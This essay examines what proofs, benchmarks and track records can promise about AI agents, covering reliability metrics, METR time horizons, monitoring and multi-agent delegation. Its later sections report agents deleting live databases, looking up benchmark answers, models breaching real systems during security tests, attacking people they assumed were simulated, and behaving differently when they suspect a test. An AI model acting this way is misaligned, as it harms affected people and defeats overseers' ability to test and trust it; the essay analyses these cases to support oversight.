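In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of reusable code. Claude wrote the proofs, which a computer can check, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify one operating-system kernel, seL4.

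Each proof holds under stated conditions. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, provided the programs run as a single sequence of instructions and their inputs do not exceed a certain size.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains how an unreliable model can still produce reliable proofs. The model writes a proof, and a separate program called a proof checker rejects it if it is invalid, so the model has to try again. Because the checker is small and people have verified it, users don't need to trust the model's reasoning. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

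A proof about code that an agent has written covers only the code, and the agent could still do something harmful, such as delete a database. The code is fixed and each instruction has a defined meaning, so a proof can cover every input that meets the stated conditions. The agent's next action depends on a model that nobody can describe that exactly, and on files, web pages and messages that nobody can list in advance.

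Proving that Railway's software correctly implemented its design would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's volume either. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion was properly authorised, and the software carried it out as it would have for any other program.

However, a proof about ordinary code can support a promise about an agent if the code controls what the agent can do. Suppose the traveller's booking agent can pay only through a small program that adds up its spending and rejects any payment that would take the total above $500. A proof that this program works guarantees that the agent won't spend more than $500, whatever the model does. The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to pay, so it would fail if the agent found her credit card number in an old email.

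The payment program, like a card limit, can't ensure that the agent buys the right ticket. A proof can't ensure this either, because nobody has a formula that defines the right ticket for every trip. People have to rely on statistical evidence for promises of this kind.

### Missing rules, wrong models and lost work

A proven rule can still have gaps. Weld and Etzioni's rule about files protects only files that existed when the agent started. If a colleague saves a new file while the agent is working, the agent could delete it without breaking the rule. Weld and Etzioni avoid this problem by assuming that nobody else changes anything, which is rarely true in an office. The rule would also let the agent copy a confidential file onto a tape that the whole company can read.

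Some harms are also hard to express as simple prohibitions, because a task may require some amount of them. Weld and Etzioni give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, so the question is how many. They wanted a rule telling the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but the agent might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

A false assumption can defeat both a prompt and a formal check. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that was its mistake, a planner working from the same assumption would also have approved the deletion, with a valid proof that it was safe. A token without access to live data would have protected the data whatever the agent assumed. But the people who choose tokens can also be wrong, as Crane was when he did not know what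 his company's token allowed.

Rules can also stop an agent from doing useful work. Weld and Etzioni's planner may have to search much longer for a plan when fewer actions are permitted, and may never finish. They considered requiring agents to prevent harm by others as well as avoid causing it, but concluded that such an agent might spend all its time looking for danger, and expected users to find it extremely annoying.

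One response is to reserve absolute rules for the worst outcomes, as Weld and Etzioni did when they let orders override tidiness but not safety. Another is to make more actions reversible, so that fewer of them need an absolute rule. Railway's delay still lets an agent delete old test data, but gives the owner two days to notice a mistake. A delay is less useful for urgent payments or messages, where the choice is often between blocking the action beforehand and accepting the risk.

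## How much can tests and a track record promise?

Nobody can prove that the traveller's booking agent will buy the right ticket on every trip, but a tester can count how often it does. Suppose it gets 98% of bookings right. The traveller's confidence in the next booking should then depend on how many bookings the tester counted, how closely the next one resembles them, and how bad the failures were.

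Developers usually report average accuracy, the share of test tasks an agent completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this figure leaves out much of what people need to know before they depend on an agent.

### Two agents that both score 50 per cent

A steady agent that always succeeds on the same half of its tasks and always fails on the rest has an average accuracy of 50 per cent. So does an erratic agent that succeeds half the time on each task. After a few trials the traveller would know that the steady agent can book trains but not ferries, and she could use it for trains. She could not predict whether the erratic agent would get tonight's booking right, however long she had used it.

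Rabanser and colleagues capture this difference with a measure called outcome consistency. They run each task several times, find the share of runs that succeed, p, and average this quantity over all the tasks:

(2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0, so the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0. The value drops quickly between these extremes, to 0.64 for a task that succeeds nine times in ten and 0.04 for one that succeeds three times in five. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five. Two customers with identical claims could get different answers, which might expose the airline to legal action.

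According to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton group's results website, the first version of the formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, and four readers independently pointed this out. The corrected score is based on the runs that took place, so luck still affects it. With five runs per task, even the erratic agent would score about 0.2 on average, because it would sometimes succeed or fail four or five times by chance.

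### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making have long treated reliability as several properties. Rabanser and colleagues took four such properties from these fields and defined twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Success or failure, the kinds of action it takes, their order, and the time and money it uses |
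| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy when tools fail, when data arrive in a new format, and when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | The share of tasks without a violation, and the severity of the violations |

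Calibration means that an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it says it is 80 per cent sure. Discrimination means that it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

Suppose two agents review code and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The first assigns 70 per cent confidence to every review. It is perfectly calibrated, but a programmer can't use its confidence to decide which reviews to check. Its Brier score is 0.79, on a scale where 1 is best. The second assigns 95 per cent confidence when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong. It scores 0.97, and a programmer could accept its confident reviews and check the rest.

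Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but leave safety out. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent would look good in an average, so they want safety treated as a separate requirement.

But their safety score is also an average. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, which runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in four tasks out of 100. For anyone with a lot to lose, the number of serious violations is a better measure than this score.

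### A test of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

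Each model attempted every task five times. The group also tried five rewordings of each request, changed data formats and made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2. Some agents went straight to websites that host GAIA's solutions, so the group had to stop them from looking up the answers.

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the models' accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80 per cent, while their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. However, the narrow range in reliability partly reflects how it is scored. The least accurate model had an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the most accurate model's 0.85, because it failed so regularly. Most models also scored near the maximum for coping with broken tools, which left little room to improve.

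Rewording a request without changing its meaning reduced one model's accuracy by about a quarter. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common safety violation.

The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had failed. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.75 on discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the most accurate model scored 0.54. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, lists Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.80 on the two benchmarks, where higher is better. An agent that ignored the task and reported its average accuracy every time would have scored 0.84 and 0.77, so GPT-5.5's confidence would have hardly helped a user decide which results to check.

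By late November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger models, but the tracker still included nothing newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The newer models may be more consistent simply because they are more accurate. An agent with an average accuracy of 95 per cent must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, because it fails too rarely for its results to vary much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and an agent with that average must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.92 on those problems.

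Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Recent evidence supports them. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. High accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't ensure that an agent will handle a reworded request or a changed database.

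### How many successes in a row?

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, if the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is more than 99.99 per cent. Benchmarks sometimes report this second figure, which suits a mathematician who needs one correct proof but not an airline that needs its agent to handle every refund correctly. To have a 90 per cent chance of eight successes in a row, the agent must succeed 98.7 per cent of the time on each attempt.

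Multiplying the probabilities of success is valid only if the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent for the steady agent, because if it can do the task at all, it will succeed eight times out of eight. But a person who gives it eight different tasks at random has to multiply the probabilities again.

The opposite calculation starts from a clean record and asks how high the failure rate could still be. If an agent fails with probability q, it gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately

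q = 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on an agent's failure rate is 1 per cent, because an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time would get through 300 runs without failing only about one time in 20. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 475 runs in total, instead of 300, to keep the bound at 1 per cent.

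The arithmetic of delegation gave the success rates an agent needs when success is worth 100 and doing the work by hand is worth 60. The 3/n rule, or the exact formula when n is small, converts each rate into the number of clean runs needed to support it.

| Arrangement | Success rate the agent needs | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failure costs 10,000 | 0.996 | About 750 |
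| Failure costs 10,000, but a check costing 10 catches 90% of failures | 0.973 | About 110 |
| Something limits the cost of any failure to 100 | 0.80 | 14 |
| She can undo any failure at no cost | 0.60 | 6 |

A spending limit therefore makes statistical evidence much easier to collect and reduces the harm from a failure. Without one, the traveller could hardly collect enough evidence herself. At one trip a week, 750 trips would take her more than 14 years, and 30,000 would take nearly six centuries. She has to rely on a vendor that pools many customers' records, and hope that her trips are like theirs.

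Benchmarks of ordinary size can't support strong promises either. An agent that completed all 26 τ-bench tasks could still fail on about 11 per cent of new tasks of the same kind. Running each task five times gives 130 runs, but if the agent performs consistently, the repeats add little because they only show that it can still do the same 26 tasks.

The size of the test matters just as much when a developer reports no failures. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0 per cent. This is a large improvement, but no failures in 100 cases would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent, and no failures in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent.

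### Why a 27-hour time horizon is not a promise

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes probably the best-known measure of what agents can do, the 50 per cent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to do tasks that an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had reached about 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks by November 2026.

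METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the result is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. A result of 27 hours measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, and does not mean that it can work unattended for that long.

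A 50 per cent success rate is a sensible threshold for tracking progress, but someone who delegates a task as long as an agent's time horizon should expect the agent to fail half the time. Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. If the same ratio held for a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent, its 80 per cent horizon would be about five hours.

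METR does not publish a figure for 99 per cent. Estimating one would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve that far gives about half a minute, and the same ratio would give about six minutes for the 27-hour model. These are rough extrapolations, and the curve may have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. In that range, giving an agent shorter tasks would barely improve its reliability.

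METR's data also show that real agents fall between the steady agent and the erratic one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could identify the reliable third could depend on GPT-5 for those tasks, even though its average success rate across the whole group is close to 50 per cent.

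The horizons are quite uncertain. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a new set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the estimated speed of progress by less than 10 per cent. So the chart is good evidence that agents are improving fast, but weaker evidence of how good they are now, which a person deciding whether to delegate needs to know.

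Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks that employees assign them than on METR's original tasks.

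### When a good record stops applying

A record of success describes a particular agent in particular conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated set of conditions, and evidence from those conditions. For the booking agent, a failure might be any ticket that makes the traveller late or exceeds her budget. The conditions might be rail trips in one country, and the evidence might be 3,000 bookings by the current version.

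Failure has to be defined carefully. Pan and colleagues count an agent as successful when it recognises that it lacks information and passes the decision to a person. That is reasonable, but an agent that declined every booking would then have a perfect record, so the vendor would also have to report how often the agent finishes the job.

Evidence can also become outdated when a system changes. Pan and colleagues say that developers must retest the affected parts of a system whenever they change its model, instructions or tools. It can be hard to tell which parts are affected. Gordon could list which changes to a simple plan would leave a proof intact, but even a seemingly harmless rewording can alter how well an LLM agent performs. A vendor that handles 1,000 bookings a month would need two and a half years to collect 30,000 error-free bookings, and would probably replace the model several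 times before then.

Rare, severe failures are the hardest to measure, because calculating a rate requires knowing how many opportunities the agent had to fail. Agents deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS, for example, but these incidents can't show how often that happens, because nobody has counted the sessions in which an agent could have done so.

Even a very large count can mislead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as severe.

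Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to do anything similar. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The two investigations covered different models and tests, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But a model could have an excellent overall record and still fail one time in five in circumstances that the record barely includes.

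### Agents that suspect a test

A test is most useful if the agent behaves the same way in it as at work, which is hard to assume when the agent may recognise the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

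A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that relate more closely to behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. It found such signs in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

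Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure but suspects a test in 96 per cent of them. If its suspicion makes no difference, all 300 runs count and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, just 12 runs are informative and the bound rises to about 22 per cent. Both cases produce the same 300 clean runs, so running more tests of the same kind is an inefficient way to tell which case holds.

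An agent can also behave worse when it suspects that it is in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI reran simulated versions of the test that had affected real people. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This belief does not fully excuse its conduct, because it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

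That advice seems right, since an agent that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when an agent suspects it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

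### Collecting evidence while the agent works

One answer to these problems is to keep measuring after release. Real use produces far more runs than laboratory testing could, including awkward requests that testers didn't think of. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats this as one part of oversight, alongside auditing models before release and investigating incidents afterwards. Developers typically have a second AI system review an agent's actions and written reasoning, and stop the agent if it seems about to cause harm.

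A monitoring record includes only the failures that the monitor notices. If the monitor notices half of all failures, 300 runs without an alarm give an upper bound of 2 per cent on the failure rate instead of 1. Before its larger search, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might involve internet access, and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because that scan had overlooked a set of transcripts. UK AISI also warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

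Releasing an agent in stages limits the damage it can do while evidence about its performance accumulates. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying users over the following days. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated trial to real work. They would set higher standards for an agent that acts alone than for one whose output a person reviews.

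Starting with reversible tasks also makes the evidence cheaper to collect. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs will fail about 30 times in 30,000. If each failure costs 10,000, the total is 300,000, whereas failures that someone can undo cost very little.

Success in a safe setting may not carry over to a dangerous one. The PocketOS agent could delete live data because it found a powerful access token in an unrelated file. In an isolated trial without that token, the agent could not have deleted the live database, no matter how many times the company ran it.

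## What happens to a guarantee when several agents work together?

Suppose a company runs two software agents on the same computers. Both obey the rule that every file must exist on disk or on tape. One agent is short of tape and erases some backups, because the files are still on disk. At the same time, the other is short of disk space and deletes those files, because they are on tape. The company loses the files even though each agent had a valid proof that its plan was safe.

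Each proof assumed that nothing else would change the files while the agent worked, but the other agent did change them. A track record has the same weakness if the agent earned it working alone. *Multi-Agent Systems*, an article from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that models of individual agents have treated other agents and people as part of the environment. To work in a mixed group, an agent needs a way to represent what the others are thinking, and its designers need models of how people decide and communicate.

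### Ten steps and two checkers

Suppose a job passes through ten agents, and each does its own step correctly 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps go right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To bring the whole job up to 95 per cent, each agent would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time.

If the agents' errors are not independent, the 60 per cent figure is wrong, and the individual success rates are not enough to correct it. The team would succeed 95 per cent of the time if all ten agents failed on the same jobs, and only 50 per cent of the time if no two ever failed on the same job. So a buyer with ten accurate guarantees of 95 per cent knows only that the team's success rate is between 50 and 95 per cent.

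Shared errors help when every step of a job must succeed, because a job that fails at ten steps is no worse than a job that fails at one. They do harm when agents check work. Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but 10 per cent if they miss the same errors, which makes the second checker useless.

Even checkers with nothing else in common can miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose one error in ten is subtle, and each checker misses 55 per cent of the subtle errors and 5 per cent of the rest. Each still misses 10 per cent overall. But together they miss

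0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25 per cent,

which is more than three times what simple multiplication suggests. A third checker of the same kind would reduce this to 1.7 per cent, whereas three independent checkers would miss only 0.1 per cent.

Where the checks go also matters. The table below shows how often an uncaught error would spoil the ten-step job if the agents' errors were independent and someone corrected every error the checks caught.

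| Arrangement | Jobs with an uncaught error |
|---|---|
| No checks | 40% |
| A check after each step that catches 90% of errors | 5% |
| A check after each step that catches 40% of errors | 26% |
| One check at the end that catches 90% of faulty jobs | 4% |

The checker that catches only 40 per cent might tend to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. The single check at the end does slightly better than checking every step, but it sends back 36 per cent of all jobs. It also comes too late if one of the steps was a payment or an email.

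### Copies of the same model

The agents in a team may all run on one LLM with different instructions, so that one copy writes a program and another reviews it. If the model learned something false in training about how a database handles deletions, both copies will have the same error. Tomašev and colleagues call the wider problem "cognitive monoculture". When many agents depend on a few models or safety-training methods, one flaw can cause failures in many places at once.

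Adding a second copy of an agent helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If the agent always succeeds on the same half of its tasks, two copies are no better than one. If it succeeds half the time on every task, at least one of two copies will succeed 75 per cent of the time, but somebody still has to work out which answer is right.

GPT-5 was only partly consistent, with mixed results on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If it had an even chance of success on each of those mixed tasks, running a second copy would raise the overall chance of at least one success per task from 50 to 58 per cent. So the consistency that makes a single agent easier to depend on also makes its copies worse at catching each other's errors.

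A reviewer that runs on a different model from the agent it checks should catch more errors than one that runs on the same model. But the two models may still tend to miss the same errors, so multiplying their miss rates isn't reliable unless they have been tested together.

### Rules for the whole team

A proof about a team has to cover the possible combinations of its members' states. Gordon's two rovers and lander were easy to check because each had only two or three states, for at most 27 combinations. Ten machines with three states each would have up to 59,049. The Electric Elves planner distinguished 2,800 situations for each meeting. Two such agents whose decisions affected each other would have up to 7.84 million combined situations, and three would have up to about 22 billion.

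Many of these combinations may never occur, and a well-designed checking program can skip some of them. But the machines still have to be checked together. The second rover must never deliver samples while the lander is transmitting, and the two machines could break that rule even if each one's own plan were faultless. LLM agents make the problem harder because they don't come with a list of states to combine.

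Some guarantees still hold for a team if something that all the agents share enforces them. Three agents with a limit of $500 each could spend $1,500 of the traveller's money. But if all three can pay only through one program that stops their combined spending at $500, the limit holds for the team. Similarly, a storage system that blocked the deletion of a file's last copy would have protected the company's files from both agents.

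This works for prohibitions, but a duty that falls on the whole team, such as keeping a building site safe, is harder to enforce. Perhaps no agent can do that alone, and the best agent for the job may change from hour to hour. The site could then be unsafe even if every agent followed its own rules.

### Asimov's laws in a team

In *Asimovian Multiagents*, Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2006) tried to use the first two of Asimov's laws to provide guarantees for teams of people and agents, because complex mixed teams had failed in unexpected ways. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the first. The researchers identified three difficulties in applying these laws.

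Asimov's laws of robotics are difficult to apply to teams because he wrote them with a single robot and a single person in mind. In a team, two people may give conflicting orders, or an order that protects one person may endanger another. "Harm" is also too abstract for a program to use, so designers have to define it for each setting. It might mean buildings lost for a fire engine, or a missed deadline for an office assistant.

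*Asimovian Multiagents* focuses mostly on the remaining difficulty, which is uncertainty. Neither people nor agents have perfect information, so an agent often can't be sure that an order would cause harm. Schurr and Varakantham's group argue that agents must detect this uncertainty and resolve it while still obeying the laws. They tried this in two settings and had to implement the laws differently in each, which suggests that designers can't simply copy a working version from one team to another.

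Requiring an agent to obey is risky if the person giving the orders may be wrong. Two members of the group had already seen this in a simulated disaster.

### When human input made things worse

DEFACTO is a simulation in which a person acts as incident commander for a team of fire engines, each controlled by its own agent. In *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005) asked three volunteers to fight fires spreading between buildings in a city. Each volunteer completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, with four, six or ten engines.

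In some runs the commander assigned all the engines to fires. In others the agents assigned engines where they could, either individually or as a team, and passed the remaining decisions to the commander. The researchers compared these arrangements with a team of agents working without a person.

With four engines, agents working alone saved about 50 buildings, and the arrangements that included a person did better. With ten engines, agents working alone beat every other arrangement for two of the three volunteers. For two volunteers, the arrangements that shared decisions between person and agents saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four, while agents working alone kept improving. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had concluded that human involvement always helped.

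A model by Schurr and colleagues explains part of this result. It assumes that a person makes better decisions than the agents but starts later and can direct only a limited number of engines well. Suppose an engine does 10 units of work under a human commander and 4 under its own agent, and the commander can handle at most five engines. Ignoring the delay, four engines do 40 units under the commander and 16 under their agents, but fifteen engines do 50 under the commander and 60 under their agents.

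The model doesn't explain why six engines did worse than four. The group found that the volunteers sent fewer engines to each fire, and a fire is more likely to go out when more engines fight it. The volunteers mostly gave about as many orders as before, but one gave 58 instead of 116 in one arrangement, so poorer orders may not be the whole explanation.

The experiment had only three volunteers and three runs behind each result, so it can't show how often a trained fire commander would make a team worse. It does show that adding a person to a team of agents doesn't always improve it. Schurr gave a slightly more favourable summary in USC Viterbi's *Computer Science Thesis Helps Train Firefighters* (2007), saying that people did better than small groups of agents and barely better than large ones. Schurr also said that even a poor proposal from the agents could help when the disagreement led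 to a compromise.

If commanders are sometimes wrong, agents need a way to respond to a doubtful order other than obeying or refusing. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) describes a planner that works out whether there is enough time to settle a disagreement with the commander before the deadline. The earlier Electric Elves planner assumed that any user who replied was right.

A test of the planner used six fire engines and a simulated commander, and assumed that half of the agents' objections were useful. A team that always obeyed or always refused would therefore be wrong in half of the disputed cases. Across 50 runs for each setting, the planner saved more buildings on average than either fixed policy.

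The benefit shrank as discussions took longer. The fires became uncontrollable after 8.7 seconds, so a discussion lasting 12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2, would end in time only about once in 20. Even then the planner did slightly better, by a statistically significant margin. But the researchers chose how long the simulated commander took to discuss an order and how often the agents were right to object, both of which a real team would have to estimate.

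### Chains of delegation

Agents can also give orders to other agents. The traveller might ask her booking agent to arrange a whole trip, and it might pass the hotel booking to a second agent, which passes the payment to a third. She has dealt only with the first and may not know that the others exist.

Agents can distort a user's instructions as they pass them on. If each of three hand-overs preserves what the user wanted 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the instructions survive all three about 86 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models generally comply with a request unless it clearly breaks a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through several agents without any of them questioning it. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous, and to query it or ask a person.

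Their framework for delegation also sets requirements for authority, verification and accountability.

An agent that delegates part of a task must pass on only the authority that part needs. If a traveller's budget is $500 and the hotel costs $120, the hotel agent should get permission to spend only $120, and only on a room. Anyone who hijacks the hotel agent can then waste at most $120. For high-stakes work, a person may have to approve the permission first, and it should expire when the task ends.

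The framework also limits which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent can be good at a task but a poor judge of other agents. An outside party may then have to approve the transfer. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system should cancel the permissions that agent has passed down the chain. These limits work only if agents can't find broader permissions elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file.

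Tomašev and colleagues propose that, before any work begins, the delegating agent keep dividing a job until somebody can check each piece, for example with an automated test. The booking agent then checks the hotel agent's work and sends a signed report up the chain. Whoever receives the report checks the booking agent's own work and confirms that it verified the hotel agent's.

A signature proves who vouched for the work, but not that the work is right. Suppose the hotel agent makes a mistake in 10 per cent of its bookings. If the booking agent catches 90 per cent of these mistakes, 1 per cent of all bookings are wrong and still carry a signature. If the two agents share a model and the booking agent catches only 40 per cent, that share rises to 6 per cent. The framework suggests that a trusted third party certify how well an agent monitors others. This would help if the certifier tested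 the monitoring agent on the agents it supervises.

Under the rules on accountability, an agent is responsible for everything it has accepted, including the parts it delegated to others. In a long chain, however, the traveller can't be expected to audit an agent five steps away. The framework therefore adds "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. A permanent record shows who delegated what to whom. Since software has no money of its own, accepting responsibility means little unless a person, company or insurer will pay for the agent's failures.

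When a task fails, the response depends on whether the task is reversible. The system may automatically reassign a reversible task to another agent, but if an irreversible and important task fails, it must stop or call a person. The rule is sensible, but it requires agents to recognise which tasks are irreversible, and the PocketOS agent guessed wrongly about what its deletion would affect.

### Does one bad agent spoil trust in the others?

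When one agent in a team fails, a person may lose trust in only that agent or in all of them. Researchers call these patterns component-specific trust and system-wide trust. Whether losing trust in all the agents is a mistake depends on what they have in common. It can look like a mistake when, for example, a traveller stops using a good train-booking agent because a separate hotel agent let her down.

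Suppose a traveller uses a hotel agent and a train agent, and any model has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound. Agents that run on a sound model fail at 1 per cent of their tasks, and agents that run on an unsound one fail at 20 per cent. Before she has seen either agent work, the traveller should expect each to fail 2.9 per cent of the time. If the hotel agent then fails at its first task, the probability that its model is unsound rises to 69 per cent. She should now expect the train agent to fail 14 per cent of the time if it runs on the same model, but still 2.9 per cent if its model is unrelated. She therefore needs to know which model each agent runs on, and a product may not make that clear.

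Chung and colleagues studied trust in teams of two people and two agents. Thirty teams moved coloured blocks in ten trials each. The people searched for the blocks and told the agents which to move. In some trials both agents were completely reliable, in others both were 50 per cent reliable, and in the rest the team had one of each. After every trial, participants rated their trust in each teammate and in the team.

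This design lets researchers compare how much people trust a perfect agent when its partner is also perfect and when its partner is not. Chung and colleagues emphasise their findings about the team as a whole. In teams that finished faster, the two people tended to trust the team more, agree more closely in their trust ratings, and communicate more effectively. This doesn't show that trust made teams faster, because quick success could also raise trust.

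There is little other evidence on how distrust spreads. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) notes that most research on trust in robots has paired one person with one robot, and that relatively little has studied real teams of several moving robots. This gap matters in emergencies, where people may have to rely immediately on teammates they have never worked with. The National Academies present a model of trust between one person and one machine, which doesn't cover larger groups or how distrust might spread through reputation.

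Distrust can also pass between people, for example when one operator warns another about an agent. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) compares how trust in autonomous systems spreads between friends and between strangers.

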